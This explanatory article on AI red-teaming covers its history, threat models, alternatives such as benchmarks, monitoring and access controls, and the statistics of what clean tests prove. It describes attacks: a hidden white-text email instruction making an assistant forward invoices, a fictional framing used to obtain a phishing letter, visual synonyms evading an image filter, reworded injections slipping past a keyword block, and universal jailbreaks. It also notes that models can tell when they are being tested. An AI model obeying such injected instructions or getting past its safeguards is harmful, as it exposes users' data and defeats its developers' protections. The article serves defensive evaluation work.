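# When to use red-teaming for generative AI, and when to pair it with other safeguards and tests

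## What is red-teaming, and what are the alternatives to it?

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail so that its developers can fix the failures before they do harm. Companies and governments use it mostly on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content on request. The alternatives include other kinds of tests, as well as limits on what an AI system can do.

An assistant that reads a user's email and can send replies is built around a model, the trained network that takes in text and produces text. The system is the model together with everything the developer puts around it: standing instructions, a connection to the mailbox, a tool that sends messages, filters that check text on its way in or out, and the screen the user sees. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes most AI systems as one or more models inside many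 layers of ordinary software, and points out that attackers target the weakest point, whichever layer it is in.

The difference between a model and a system matters for testing because a model on its own can only produce bad text, while a system with a sending tool can also send it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent (a system that takes actions) that answers politely while leaking data through one of its tools. Testing only the agent's text would miss the leak.

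A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm. The email assistant might have several, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests and a filter that blocks outgoing bank details. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user might get the assistant to write a phishing letter (a message that tricks people into handing over passwords) by presenting it as a scene from a novel. Prompt injection places instructions in material that the system reads. For example, a stranger sends the user an email with a line of white text on a white background, which tells the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The assistant follows the instruction, and the user may never notice.

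Different people carry out these two attacks, and a tester needs to decide which of them to imitate. A threat model describes who might cause harm, with what means, through which route and to whom. In the threat model for the invoices, the attacker is an outsider who knows only the user's address, acts through incoming mail, and harms the user and the user's customers. In the one for the phishing letter, the attacker is the user, who has a legitimate account, types straight into the assistant, and harms strangers. A team that prepares only for the dishonest user will learn little about the outsider's attacks.

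The assistant can also fail with no attacker anywhere near it, so it helps to keep three properties apart:

- **Security** is resistance to attackers. The forwarded invoices are a security failure.
- **Reliability** is working correctly and consistently in ordinary use. The assistant is unreliable if the user asks it to accept a meeting on Tuesday and it writes back agreeing to Thursday, even if it gets the day right nine times out of ten.
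- **Safety** is not causing serious harm. Suppose a relative writes to ask how much of a medicine a child can take, and the assistant replies with a dangerous dose.

The properties overlap, since the wrong dose is also a reliability failure and an attacker could have planted it. Definitions also vary. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses "AI safety" to cover harm from both misuse and malfunction, and "AI security" to cover defence against malicious actors. It criticises much AI red-teaming because testers who only type prompts tend to neglect security.

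### From war games to chatbots

Red-teaming is older than computers. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, start with Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, credit the US military with the term and trace the colour to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in Cold War exercises. The colours probably came before the phrase, since Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, date the formal use of "red team" to the 1960s. In all these accounts, an army has some of its own people play the enemy to find its weak points before the real enemy does.

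Computer security adopted the idea. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency set up red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems. In June 1997 the agency played the red team in Eligible Receiver, an unannounced Defense Department exercise with mock cyber attacks. In the same tradition, the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation. The team's objective is to improve the organisation's defences by demonstrating what successful attacks do and what works against them.

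*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed extending red-teaming to AI, but left open what skills people would need to undermine AI systems. The practice was widely adopted after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked language models from several companies. Their challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, or to reveal a fake credit card number.

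By then the term had broadened. A computer-security red team breaks into something, whereas much AI red-teaming means coaxing a chatbot into saying what it shouldn't, which some experts consider closer to stress-testing software. The field has no agreed definition, but a workable one that covers both is a bounded effort, by people or software, to make an AI system fail by probing it as an attacker or a difficult user would. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reserves the term for third-party evaluation, which would exclude a developer's own team.

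The best-known official definition of AI red-teaming comes from *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which was in force only briefly. The order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. It added that dedicated teams most often do this work, using adversarial methods to look for problems such as discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse.

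This is broader than the security definition. The order did not strictly require anyone to imitate an attacker, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* points out. A team could have given the email assistant a thousand ordinary scheduling requests, counted the wrong dates, and called that red-teaming.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* still uses the first sentence of the definition almost word for word. A later order takes a voluntary approach. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry and other agencies to coordinate the evaluation and, where necessary, repair of security flaws in AI models, according to a summary by the law firm Nixon Peabody, *Executive order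 on AI and security* (2026).

### Penetration tests and audits

Penetration testing is easy to confuse with red-teaming. In a penetration test, according to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) distinguishes the two by purpose. A red team has a particular objective, such as obtaining a confidential dataset, while penetration testers explore one system's vulnerabilities more broadly.

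A penetration tester would work through the email assistant's login page, stored passwords and link to the mail server, looking for any weakness. A red team might set out to get one salary letter out of the mailbox and try whatever route looked promising, including a hidden instruction or a phone call to the help desk. The distinction is not firm, and NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* treats red-team exercises as a more comprehensive form of penetration testing that reflects real-world conditions, whereas ordinary penetration tests may be mainly laboratory-based.

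An audit differs more from red-teaming. It is a formal review of a system's performance and effects, or of whether an organisation complies with standards and its own procedures. An auditor of the email assistant could check, without attacking it, whether the company keeps records of complaints and follows its own rules on deleting mail. Feffer and colleagues cite an earlier warning that people who treat red-teaming as an audit may share less about possible vulnerabilities. That seems plausible, since staff who expect to be judged have a reason to keep quiet about the weak spots a red team most wants to know about.

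### The alternatives

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, which testers apply in the same way to every model. For the email assistant, it could be 500 sample emails, each with a correct reply. Automated evaluation means any test that software runs and scores without a person judging each case, and benchmarks are the most common kind.

In automated red-teaming, software writes and adapts the attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual setup as an attack model, a target and a judge, which checks whether each response counts as a failure. In other tests, a person or a written rule can do the judging. *What is Red Teaming?*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an early example at Google DeepMind. One language model generated questions, the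 company's Gopher model answered them in a chatbot role, and an automated scorer flagged the harmful answers. Researchers collected about 500,000 questions that had drawn offensive replies.

A common summary of such tests is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved. When software produces both the attacks and the scores, red-teaming begins to resemble benchmarking, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated approaches blur the line between the two. They still differ in that an attacker, human or software, can adapt after seeing a response, while a benchmark's inputs are fixed.

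In a field test, researchers study people using a system for realistic tasks in realistic conditions. For example, forty office workers might use the email assistant for a month while researchers record what goes wrong. With enough ordinary use, researchers can estimate a harm rate, which is the share of uses of a stated kind in which the system produces a harmful result. An attack success rate does not measure this, because the attackers chose the inputs. Realistic conditions also help with a newer problem, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

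Monitoring means using software or people to watch a system in use, detect failures and misuse, and respond to them. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the British online safety regulator, mentions simple forms such as user reports and spot checks on random samples of live responses. An access control limits who may use a system, or which data, tools and actions are available to it. A company might let the assistant read mail but not send it, or might close the accounts of users it catches writing phishing letters.

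| Method | What it acts on | When | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by people | A model or a whole system | Mostly before release, and after major changes | Examples of failures and the routes to them |
| Automated red-teaming | A model or a whole system | Before release, with repeats for new versions | Many examples, and an attack success rate |
| Benchmarks and other automated evaluation | Usually a model | Throughout development, and on each new version | Scores that allow comparison |
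| Field tests | People and a system together | Shortly before release, or in a limited trial | Evidence on actual use and its results |
| Monitoring | A system in use | After release, continuously | Records of real failures, and a chance to step in |
| Access controls | Users' permissions and the system's reach | Set before release, in force during use | A limit on what can happen |

### Producing information and reducing risk

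Most of the entries in the last column of the table are information, but an access control produces a change in what the system or its users can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates these two kinds of result. It lists red-teaming, benchmarks, field-testing and audits as ways to analyse and evaluate risk, and puts access control and continuous monitoring under mitigation, which means reducing identified risks.

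Red-teaming can find flaws, while safeguards limit what a system can do even if nobody has tested it. Suppose a red team discovers and reports a hidden instruction that gets the email assistant to forward invoices. The report alone doesn't make the assistant less likely to forward them. Another developer might run no tests but set the sending tool to ask for the user's approval before any message goes to a new address. The hidden instruction may work on the model just as well, but the tool won't send the invoices to a new address unless the user approves. A filter that strips account numbers from outgoing mail would also limit what the assistant could reveal, with or without testing.

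In the second developer's case, by contrast, nobody knows how often users click "approve" without reading, or whether an attacker can bypass the approval step by replying within an existing conversation. Finding out requires a test, and red-teaming is an obvious candidate. The developer could learn something about the approval step even from a test that finds no failure, though the test would not make the step stronger.

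Monitoring can both provide information and prevent harm. A log of the assistant's sent messages that somebody reads once a quarter only provides information, and does so late. The same data prevents harm if software uses it to halt the assistant when it starts sending invoices to a new address.

Even so, red-teaming often appears in lists of mitigations. Ofcom calls it both an evaluation method and an "intervention" to protect users. Part of the disagreement is about where the exercise ends. Ofcom divides red-teaming into four steps: set up the team and its objectives, attack the model, analyse the outputs, and act on the findings. The fourth step is the one that reduces risk, so anyone who counts it as part of red-teaming can fairly say that red-teaming does too. But an organisation can stop after the third. Majumdar and colleagues say that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise"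 without a process for turning findings into fixes.

Developers can act on a red-teaming finding without repairing the model. Small code changes often fix an ordinary software flaw, but Sinha and colleagues note that many of the best-known vulnerabilities in AI systems have no known fix. They advise designing systems that do not depend on the model being perfectly secure. If a prompt injection succeeds against the email assistant, the useful response may therefore be to restrict its permission to send mail and leave the model as it is. If the flaws are bad enough, the response may be to cancel the launch, an option that Ofcom advises firms to keep open.

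## How does red-teaming work, and when does it reduce risk?

Red-teaming reduces risk when someone fixes the failures that testers find and the fixes also stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. Before testing starts, the organisers choose what to attack, who will attack it, which version the testers get and how much to tell them. Each choice makes the testers more likely to find some failures and miss others.

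### What to look for

An exercise usually starts with a threat model. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, recommend starting each area of testing with a hypothesis: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" If the hypothesis is that a stranger can steal invoices through the email assistant, an attempt succeeds only if an invoice leaves the mailbox. Testers trying to steal invoices probably wouldn't notice that the assistant gets meeting dates wrong.

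OpenAI uses external red-teaming, in which people from outside the company do the testing, to discover new risks, test its safeguards, bring in specialist knowledge and get an independent assessment. One new risk testers found was that GPT-4o, a model that can listen and talk, sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. When testing safeguards, they got past the image generator DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit pictures with visual synonyms, which describe something that looks like the forbidden thing without naming it (as "red liquid" might for blood). OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system. The company also drew on scientists' specialist knowledge to examine how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Using independent experts makes the results easier to trust because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest.

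These purposes call for different exercises. Testers need freedom to explore when the aim is to find new risks, but a test of a filter has to be run with the filter switched on. Feffer and colleagues studied public reports of six exercises and surveyed 104 research papers, and found that organisers are often vague about their purpose. Five of the exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the sixth was the public event at DEF CON. Some had a specific target, such as risks to national security, but broad aims such as finding "harmful" behaviour were more common.

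Even red-teaming with a broad aim requires deciding which harms count. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts, most of them doctoral students. One had chosen mainly requests for illegal advice and considered fake news about celebrities less severe. That ranking is defensible, but a model could pass the resulting test and still write convincing fake news about celebrities. Interviewees who reused an existing collection also adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it.

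### Who does the testing

In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdworkers and visitors to a live event spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. They tended to stick to risks where a harmful answer was easy to get, so risks that were harder to trigger may have gone untested. A crowdworker with 40 minutes to test the email assistant would sensibly collect a few rude replies. Few would work out how to plant an instruction in one email that takes effect only when the assistant opens another. The organisers could end up with hundreds of failures and still not know that the invoices were at risk.

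Experts usually got more time, and two of the exercises continued for six or seven months before release. Experts can also judge answers that a crowdworker can't. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and professionals from fields including chemistry, law and cybersecurity to test GPT-4. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts and taught them how to jailbreak its models. The training was probably wise, since an expert on pathogens may know little about getting past a model's refusals.

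But experts mostly find problems in their own fields, so a field may get no attention if nobody thinks to invite an expert from it. None of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had red-teamed with experts from outside computer science. One interviewee said it would take a professional to judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

It also matters whether the testers work for the developer. Feffer and colleagues note that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest, while an external team may recommend blocking one but often lacks the power to enforce it. External testers aren't fully independent either. OpenAI's staff generally set the first priorities, and testers who hope to be invited back have some reason to be lenient. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders with research or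 business interests can gain an unfair advantage from seeing a model early.

### Which version, and with what instructions

Testers can attack a bare model, a finished product or something in between. Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access:

| Version | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model is beginning to be able to do, and the risks that safeguards will have to deal with | How the released system will behave; early versions are also harder to use and may not show all their abilities |
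| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether safeguards inside the model work, such as its training to refuse | How the released system will behave |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether some of the outer safeguards work too, such as filters | The effect of measures that start only with release, such as detecting misuse and enforcing the rules |
| After release | How the whole system stands up to attack, as users meet it | Nothing in the system itself, but users already have access when the findings arrive |

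Microsoft tested at two of these levels. First, more than 20 of its specialists explored GPT-4 without Microsoft's own safeguards, looking for as many kinds of failure as they could find. Later, more than 50 specialists attacked Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product built on GPT-4, with safeguards in place. They started with a list of risks from the first round but still found new ones. The Frontier Model Forum attributes this to the fact that risks depend heavily on the application.

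Either round alone would have missed something the developer needed to know. Testers who had only the email assistant's bare model could learn that it obeys hidden instructions, but not whether the approval step stops the message from being sent. If they had only the finished product, they might see a filter catch every account number and never discover that the model gives those numbers to anyone who asks. The developer would then not know what could happen if an attacker got around the filter.

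What testers can check also depends on how they connect to the system. A programming interface lets them send thousands of prompts by software, while the ordinary product screen shows them what users will experience. To test the invoice attack, they would also need a way to put an email in the inbox.

Organisers then have to decide how much to tell the testers. A narrow brief, such as "get the assistant to send an invoice to an outside address", produces results that are easy to compare and act on. But it is a poor way to discover unexpected problems, such as a model copying people's voices, because someone has to think of the problem before writing the brief. An open brief leaves room for surprises, but Feffer and colleagues found that it does not reliably produce variety, particularly when testers are short of time, because they go back to whatever worked before. None of the six exercises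 combined a large crowd, open instructions and generous resources, which the researchers thought might cover a wider range of risks.

Testers follow some limits by custom, without writing them down. Of the 22 people in the interview study, 19 worked on single-message attacks. Tests limited to these attacks can't detect that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but supply them over a longer conversation in which the user hides the purpose.

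### Recording and ranking the findings

OpenAI asks testers to record the prompt and the response (or the whole conversation), the type of problem, and how serious they think it is and why. For the invoice attack, a useful record would also include the exact email, the assistant's version and permissions, and the number of attempts. Without those details, an engineer may not be able to reproduce the failure or tell whether a fix has worked.

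Some findings are not clearly failures. Interviewees told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about attacks that worked once but not the next time, and about responses that opened with a refusal and then gave harmful content. Others described fictional bomb-making instructions that would not have helped anyone. People can reasonably classify such a response differently, depending on whether they care about whether the model complied or how dangerous its answer was. A company also has to decide whether a finding breaks one of its rules and, if no rule applies, whether to write one.

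A failure's ranking depends on the system as well as the response. Suppose the email assistant gives a slightly rude reply in one test in 10 and forwards an invoice in one test in 200. Forwarding the invoice should probably rank higher, even though it is rarer, because an attacker can send 200 emails for almost nothing.

Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions to settle these matters in advance. They want organisers to define success and the acceptable level of risk before the exercise starts. Afterwards, organisers should say who is responsible for each repair and how they will check that it works.

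### What happened to the findings

All six exercises in the study found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The developers proposed or adopted various remedies, some concrete and some purely conceptual, but often gave so few details that outsiders had trouble telling whether the problems had been dealt with. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only three of the six exercises, including a full set of 38,961 attacks for one of them.

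Similarly, developers mostly responded quietly or not at all to weaknesses published in research papers, and many of those weaknesses persisted. In one exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to make it less likely to reveal its training data, after researchers notified the company of their attack and published it 90 days later.

Against this background, the researchers say that using red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. But in all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and the researchers accept that companies may use it effectively in private.

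The absence of a cancelled launch is also weaker evidence than it may look, because the sample was only six exercises, which the researchers chose from published reports and news stories. A company that abandoned a model because of its test results would have little reason to publish them. The developers may also have fixed the worst problems before release, as OpenAI did with the visual synonyms. More recently, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and that its work with developers had led to concrete safeguards.

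OpenAI's own account overlaps with the critics'. Ahmad and colleagues cite Feffer and colleagues to support the view that red-teaming is no panacea. In their limitations section, Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings go out of date as a system changes, that the work is expensive, and that it can distress testers or reveal methods of misuse. As models improve, testers also need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is. Ahmad and colleagues call for externally specified thresholds and for accountability once testers have found a problem. Both would help with the weak follow-up that Feffer and colleagues describe.

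### From a finding to a repair and a repeatable test

Suppose the email assistant's developer responds to the invoice attack by blocking any incoming message that contains "forward the last ten invoices". This stops the original attack, but an attacker can get past the filter by writing "send recent bills to our new accountant" instead.

The patch fails because it addresses one wording of the injected instruction rather than the weakness in how the model reads text. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, explain that current models do not perfectly distinguish instructions, which they should trust, from data, which they should not. A model can therefore treat text in an email as a request. A broader fix might be to train the model on many different injected instructions, or to restrict the assistant's permission to send email.

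A finding can also become a test that the developer runs again on every new version. Open-ended red-teaming of DALL-E 3 uncovered gaps in its handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then used GPT-4 to write many more prompts like the testers'. A classifier, also based on GPT-4, checked whether the language model in front of the image generator had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it sufficiently. Because this evaluation was automated, OpenAI could repeat it quickly and cheaply.

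Such a test is good at catching an old problem that has come back, for instance because later training undid the fix. It is much less informative about new attacks, since every prompt in it is based on something the developer has already seen.

### Do repairs hold against new attacks?

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind used automated red-teaming to produce thousands of successful prompt injections in settings much like an email assistant's. They paired the attacks with responses that ignored the injected instruction and did what the user had asked, and the company used these pairs to train Gemini 2.5. When the researchers replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

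They then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The success rate fell by an average of about 47 percentage points across three attack methods and two routes for extracting a passport number. One method, which relies on random-looking text, almost stopped working. Another, which refines instructions in ordinary language, still succeeded 53.6% of the time when the number was sent out by email. It succeeded 94.6% of the time, down from 100%, when the number was sent out through a calendar event, a route the training had not covered. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks.

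The two Gemini models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repair. Still, the replayed attacks clearly made the model look safer than it was. Combining the training with a second safeguard cut the 94.6% to 6.2%. This safeguard was an instruction, placed after the untrusted text, that told the model not to reveal private information.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Most failed once the researchers adapted their attacks to them, including defences that relied on training a model against a fixed set of known attacks.

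Two papers from 2026 are more encouraging. *ARES* (2026) describes an automated method for red-teaming a model and then repairing it. A second round of red-teaming after the repair uncovered vulnerabilities at a rate of 4.3%, down from 63.5%. The remaining failures were different in kind and often involved ambiguous requests. *ARES* argues that trying to remove them would typically make a model refuse too many harmless requests. An email assistant with that problem might refuse to forward an invoice when its owner asks.

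OpenAI has tried to avoid relying on old attacks by continually producing new ones. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against several defending models that were learning at the same time, so the attacker had to find a new trick whenever the defenders learned to resist an old one. OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. In a later exercise based on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, the attacker's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%.

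That is a large improvement on earlier models, but the same attacker was used to both train and test GPT-5.6, so a different attacker might succeed more often. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, but these were replayed, so they had the same weakness DeepMind had found in its own replays. The model's resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89% on the hardest attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training. Wallace and colleagues themselves describe robustness as "far from solved".

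Independent testing suggests that better safeguards make attacks harder without ruling them out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. But for biological misuse, its experts needed about 40 times as long to find one in one leading system as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. Because this compares two different systems, we can't tell how much of the gain came from red-teaming. Several hours of expert work may deter a casual attacker, but it is little extra work for a group already prepared to spend months on an attack.

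## What does a failure found prove, and what does finding none prove?

A failure that testers can reproduce proves that the version they tested can fail in that way under the conditions they used. A test that finds no failure never proves that the system can't fail. CSET (2025) draws the same distinction in its account of a workshop on AI testing, and describes red-teaming results as a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". A new model, a new filter or a different group of testers could produce different results.

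If a red team gets the email assistant to forward an invoice to a stranger, it has shown that the assistant can do this, but not how often it would happen in use. The trick may work on every mailbox, or it may depend on an email that took the team three weeks to write and that no real attacker would think of. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a deliberate search can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice.

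The success also doesn't show how much harm would follow. A thief might use the invoice to send the customer a convincing fake, or might never open it. In CSET's example of a hacker who gets help from a language model, the damage depends partly on the hacker's skill and on the network under attack. Testers who have only the model learn nothing about the network.

Testers need to reproduce a failure because language models choose their words partly at random, and because a judge can mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. But trouble reproducing a failure is only weak evidence that it was a fluke. If the invoice attack works one time in 200, an engineer who repeats it 20 times has a 90% chance of not seeing it succeed. The engineer would need about 600 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it again. For the same reason, 20 clean runs after a repair would not show that the repair had worked.

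### The chance of missing a failure

Let *p* be the harm rate, so a single test misses the failure with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the others, *n* tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model produces harmful output in 1 of every 100,000 uses, a benchmark of 520 prompts has about a 99.5% chance (0.99999⁵²⁰) of finding no failures. That is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. At that rate, a service with a million uses a day would produce harmful output about ten times daily.

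| True harm rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

*Chance that every test comes back clean, although the system has the harm rate on the left.*

The formula can also give an upper bound on the harm rate after *n* clean tests. We find the rate *p* at which the chance of *n* clean tests in a row would be only 5%, the usual cut-off. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/*n*.

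For 520 clean tests, the bound is about 0.57%, or 1 in 174. At a million uses a day, a rate that high would produce about 5,700 harmful results daily. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests. The service would handle that many uses in about seven hours, but they would count as tests only if somebody checked the results.

Doctors have relied on this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations. Drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that nobody observed in a trial, and they do so because regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

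*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about any report of zero side effects: how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, and how thorough their detection methods were. The second question also applies to AI. If a judge misses half of all failures, for example, the bound doubles to about 6/*n*.

Most benchmarks also try each prompt only once or a few times, which can miss failures that the same prompt would cause if repeated. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 openly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it had one attempt at each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it had 10,000 attempts at each. For the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to about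 18%.

### When is a clean benchmark strong evidence?

A clean benchmark result is still useful because it can help someone decide which of two harm rates is more likely, though it can't show that the rate is zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out when it does help. Kaur belongs to APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, which has a commercial interest in how much testing its customers think they need. But the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and readers can check it with a calculator.

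Kaur compares a dangerous system with an acceptable one that causes harm half as often. If the dangerous system fails on 1 prompt in 100 and the acceptable one on 1 in 200, the dangerous system has a 0.54% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, and the acceptable one has a 7.4% chance. The acceptable system is therefore about 14 times as likely to produce a clean result. Someone who began with even odds would now put the chance that the system is dangerous at about 7%.

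The same benchmark is much less useful for rarer harms. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, both systems will usually pass, and a clean result reduces the chance that the tested system is dangerous only from 50% to 44%.

| Harm rate of the dangerous system | Chance of danger after no failures in 520 | Chance of danger after one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
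| 1 in 100,000 | 49.9% | 67% |

*Both columns start from even odds. The acceptable system has half the harm rate of the dangerous one.*

Kaur's formula gives the harm rate a dangerous system must exceed for a clean benchmark to be strong evidence of safety. If "strong" means cutting the odds of danger at least tenfold, that rate is roughly 4.6/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts. For 520 prompts, it is about 1 in 113. For 100,000 prompts, which Kaur treats as the most anyone could feasibly run, it is about 1 in 22,000. Below that rate, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence.

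How strong the evidence must be depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a system is dangerous and thinks releasing a dangerous system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should want the odds of danger cut a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if the dangerous failure rate is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

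The limit of 100,000 prompts and the harm rates are both assumptions. The limit depends on budget, and a developer with cheap automated tests might be able to run many more. Kaur finds current benchmarks adequate for common harms, but a developer usually doesn't know whether the harm in question would be common in a dangerous system.

Kaur also makes the surprising claim that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The arithmetic is correct, but the claim is easy to misread. In the first row of the table, one failure in 520 also counts in the system's favour, because the dangerous system would have produced about five. A clean result just counts more strongly in its favour. The clean result counts for the system and the single failure against it, with the clean result carrying more weight, only when the dangerous system's failure rate is between about 1 in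 750 and 1 in 375.

How much a single failure proves also depends heavily on what "acceptable" means. For a severe harm, it seems reasonable to require an acceptable system to be 100 times safer than a dangerous one. In the middle row of the table, one failure would then raise the chance that the system is dangerous to 98% instead of 61%. A clean result would still lower it only to 37%.

### What counts as one trial?

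All these formulas require the number of independent trials, which is easy to overcount. Benchmarks often contain families of similar prompts, such as 25 versions of the same role-play, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 150 independent ones, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to very roughly 2%.

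Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model gave results for 328 prompts, four of which produced a response the judge considered more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. From the published figures, we can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response (between 0.3% and 3.1%), but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

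Red-teaming by a skilled person poses a more serious problem. A tester attacking the email assistant might start with an instruction in white text, see the approval step block the message, and then try replying within an existing conversation. Kaur argues that a hundred such attempts are only one trial, so the tester can't put 100 into the rule and report an upper bound of 3%. Each attempt depends on the ones before it, and all of them come from one person with one set of ideas. A second trial would have to start again without knowledge of the first, using a different person or, for an automated attacker, a fresh random start.

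The exact upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 95% for one trial. So after a single failed campaign, it remains plausible that 95% of such campaigns would succeed. Five failed campaigns lower the bound to 45%, and ten lower it to 26%. These bounds apply to how often a campaign succeeds, not to the share of ordinary uses that go wrong.

Finding no failure in a large red-teaming exercise can appear to prove a lot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained on examples generated from written rules. Through a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, Anthropic invited people to look for a universal jailbreak that would get a guarded model to answer ten dangerous questions. The company estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), but warned that the figure might be too high because it relied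 partly on self-reported hours. The paper reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak that extracted answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's.

The testing took thousands of hours, but it included at most as many independent trials as there were people or teams taking part. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, and attackers beat it within days (The Decoder, 2025). The earlier result was correct for an early version of the filters and a particular group of attackers, but the public demonstration brought in new attackers.

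### Would the same team have failed against a safe system?

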